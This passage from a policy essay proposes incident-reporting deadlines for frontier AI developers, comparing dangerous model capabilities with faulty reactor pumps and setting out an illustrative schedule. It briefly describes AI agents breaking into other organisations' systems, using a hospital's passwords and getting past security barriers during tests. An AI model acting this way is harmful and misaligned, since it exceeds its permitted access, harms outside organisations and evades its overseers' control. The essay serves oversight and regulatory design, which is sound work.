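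The Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, has proposed a broader Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, supports the idea but notes that it has no counterpart to NASA. Participating organisations would run the exchange, and governments could only observe. He wants public institutions to have a formal role and the lessons to be published while individual reports stay confidential. Publishing the lessons would help developers outside the exchange, who might otherwise repeat mistakes its members already understand.

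These schemes mostly protect companies, whereas the aviation system mainly protects individuals. An engineer who thinks managers have ignored an escape is closer to a pilot who files with NASA. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public send a confidential report, but according to the Canary Institute's analysis, the sponsors left out the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Restoring them would probably be the most useful way to copy aviation here. Protected reports from companies could add to compulsory ones, but the railway example gives little reason to rely on them.

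### Is a dangerous capability an accident or a discovered condition?

Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur shut down part of an electricity grid. Nobody has used it to attack anything. The result has more in common with a faulty pump that engineers discover in a reactor than with a reactor accident:

| | Reactor accident | Faulty pump | Dangerous AI capability |
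|---|---|---|---|
| When it begins | At a moment that instruments usually record | During manufacture, perhaps years before anyone notices | At some point in training, or later when users find a better method |
| How staff learn of it | Alarms and readings | Inspection and engineering analysis | Tests that may take weeks |
| What the danger depends on | Damage already under way | Where the pump is installed and what load it must carry | Who can use the model and how well its safeguards work |
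| What staff compare it with | The plant's normal state | The pump's specification | A threshold that the developer or a regulator chose |

Ortega's definition of an incident would give AI developers a duty similar to that of reactor operators, who must report when they find a plant in a condition that its safety analysis did not cover. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose certain dangers. It would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in the case. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without cyber expertise to intercept communications on critical infrastructure. If it then discovered that the model was helping someone carry out such an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report this.

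The definition lets developers do much of the difficult thinking in advance. Ortega acknowledges that it also gives them a reason to claim as little as possible, and he suggests that the government review each document and insist on certain broad claims. He does not specify how much an event must weaken a claim before the developer has to report it. His proposal also covers only models released to the public, so it would have missed most of the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests.

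There is a serious argument for treating a dangerous capability as an emergency once outsiders can use the model. Someone may misuse a public model the day it is released, and if its weights are public too, nobody can recall every copy. A nuclear plant, by contrast, can shut down and replace a pump. While a model stays inside the company, the developer can restrict it and keep testing, so the deadline should be shorter for a model that outsiders already use.

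The comparison with the pump is limited because the wrong steel departs from what the manufacturer intended, while an AI developer may have wanted to sell a model with a strong ability to find software flaws. Test scores also depend on how hard the testers try. One team may find nothing, while another finds a dangerous ability after giving the same model better tools. A developer can therefore delay a worrying conclusion by testing lightly or by asking for one more test.

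A limit on evaluation time is more valuable for AI than for most industries. The 60 days that Part 21 gives nuclear suppliers for evaluation are probably too long for an AI model, since OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after saying the model might have reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. A developer with 60 days could release a model before reporting it.

Kolt and colleagues ask whether developers should report at fixed dates before and after release, or whenever a capability crosses a threshold. They leave the question open but note that thresholds may be harder to define. Using both would cover the weakness of each, because a report before release has a clear deadline and a report triggered by a test result covers models that the developer uses only internally.

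Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. This is the best objection to reporting capabilities, because a developer that never runs a test has nothing to disclose. A reporting duty would therefore have to include a minimum set of tests, and perhaps outside testers. Starting the reporting period when a test produces a result agreed in advance would also help, because the developer would have less room to argue about what the result meant.

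### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below illustrates how these features could fit together. No government has adopted it. For the one-hour and 24-hour tiers, the count starts when the developer's technical staff reasonably believe the event has occurred. An event that fits several tiers falls under the one whose report is due first.

| Deadline | Trigger | Recipient's action | Evidence from other sectors |
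|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, by telephone | An agent is still active in another organisation's systems without permission, or a model poses an immediate danger to life | Duty officer warns the victim, asks the developer to stop the agent and calls the police or cyber agency | Nuclear emergencies; the NRC's late notice of Three Mile Island |
| 24 hours | Someone has stolen a model's weights, or an agent's break-in at another organisation has ended | Officials question the developer and warn others at risk the same day | Pipeline cyber incidents; escapes from biological laboratories |
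| 72 hours from the first alert | An agent got past a security barrier without harming outsiders, or staff still cannot explain the alert | Specialist looks for similar cases and decides within a week whether to investigate | Part 21's interim reports; European aviation's 72-hour reports |
| 7 days from a warning-level test result, or 72 hours if outsiders already use the model; in every case before release | A capability may have crossed a threshold set in advance | Officials hold a secure briefing and arrange outside tests within a fortnight | Part 21's interim reports |
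| 30 days from the same test result | The developer must give its conclusion, or explain what is still uncertain | Officials decide whether to seek stronger safeguards or, where the law allows, restrict the model | Part 21's 60-day evaluation limit |
| 60 days from the first notice of an incident | The developer must explain the causes and what it has corrected | Officials publish the lessons without dangerous details | The NRC's written reports |
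| Every three months | Totals of blocked attempts and minor failures | Analysts look for changes and shared causes | Periodic drug reports |

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 an alert shows an agent contacting an unknown server. If staff still can't explain the contact by 9 a.m. on Thursday, they must report it as unexplained. But if at 2 p.m. on Tuesday they find that the agent is using a hospital's passwords, they must phone in a report by 3 p.m. that day. The full report is due 60 days later, on 3 April.

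Now suppose the Monday alert is instead a warning-level result in a cyber test of an unreleased model. The first notice is due on 8 February and the developer's conclusion on 3 March. If the developer wants to release the model on 5 February, it must send the first notice before then.

Nuclear emergency reporting gives some support for the one-hour tier, but only if the authority keeps someone on duty. The exact lengths of the three shortest limits have no better evidence behind them than the older deadlines they resemble.

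The capability deadlines are the most speculative. The Part 21 comparison supports limiting the time a developer can spend deciding, but it doesn't support choosing seven days or 30 in particular. Test times vary, and a short limit might produce many reports that later tests show to be false alarms. No one has measured how many developers would test less because they had to report the results. The proposed protection for companies has not been tried in this industry, and the estimated number of near-miss reports is a guess.

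Critics can use these gaps to argue that binding rules would be premature. The Frontier Model Forum warns that today's choices will be hard to revise if a major incident forces governments to act in a hurry. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, because governments have long collected data on security incidents and companies resist its collection less. He also welcomes a House bill, H.R. 9333, for starting with voluntary reports. In 2024, Dixon and Frase argued against waiting and urged governments to set up a reporting system while the stakes were still fairly low.

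The schedule could accommodate both concerns. Legislators could make the three shortest tiers binding first, because these mainly cover security events, which have the clearest triggers. They could adopt the capability deadlines as a trial that expires after two years. During the trial, the authority would record when it received each report, what it did in response, and whether the developer later withdrew the report. If officials never acted on a first capability notice within a month, developers could safely have more than seven days to send one.
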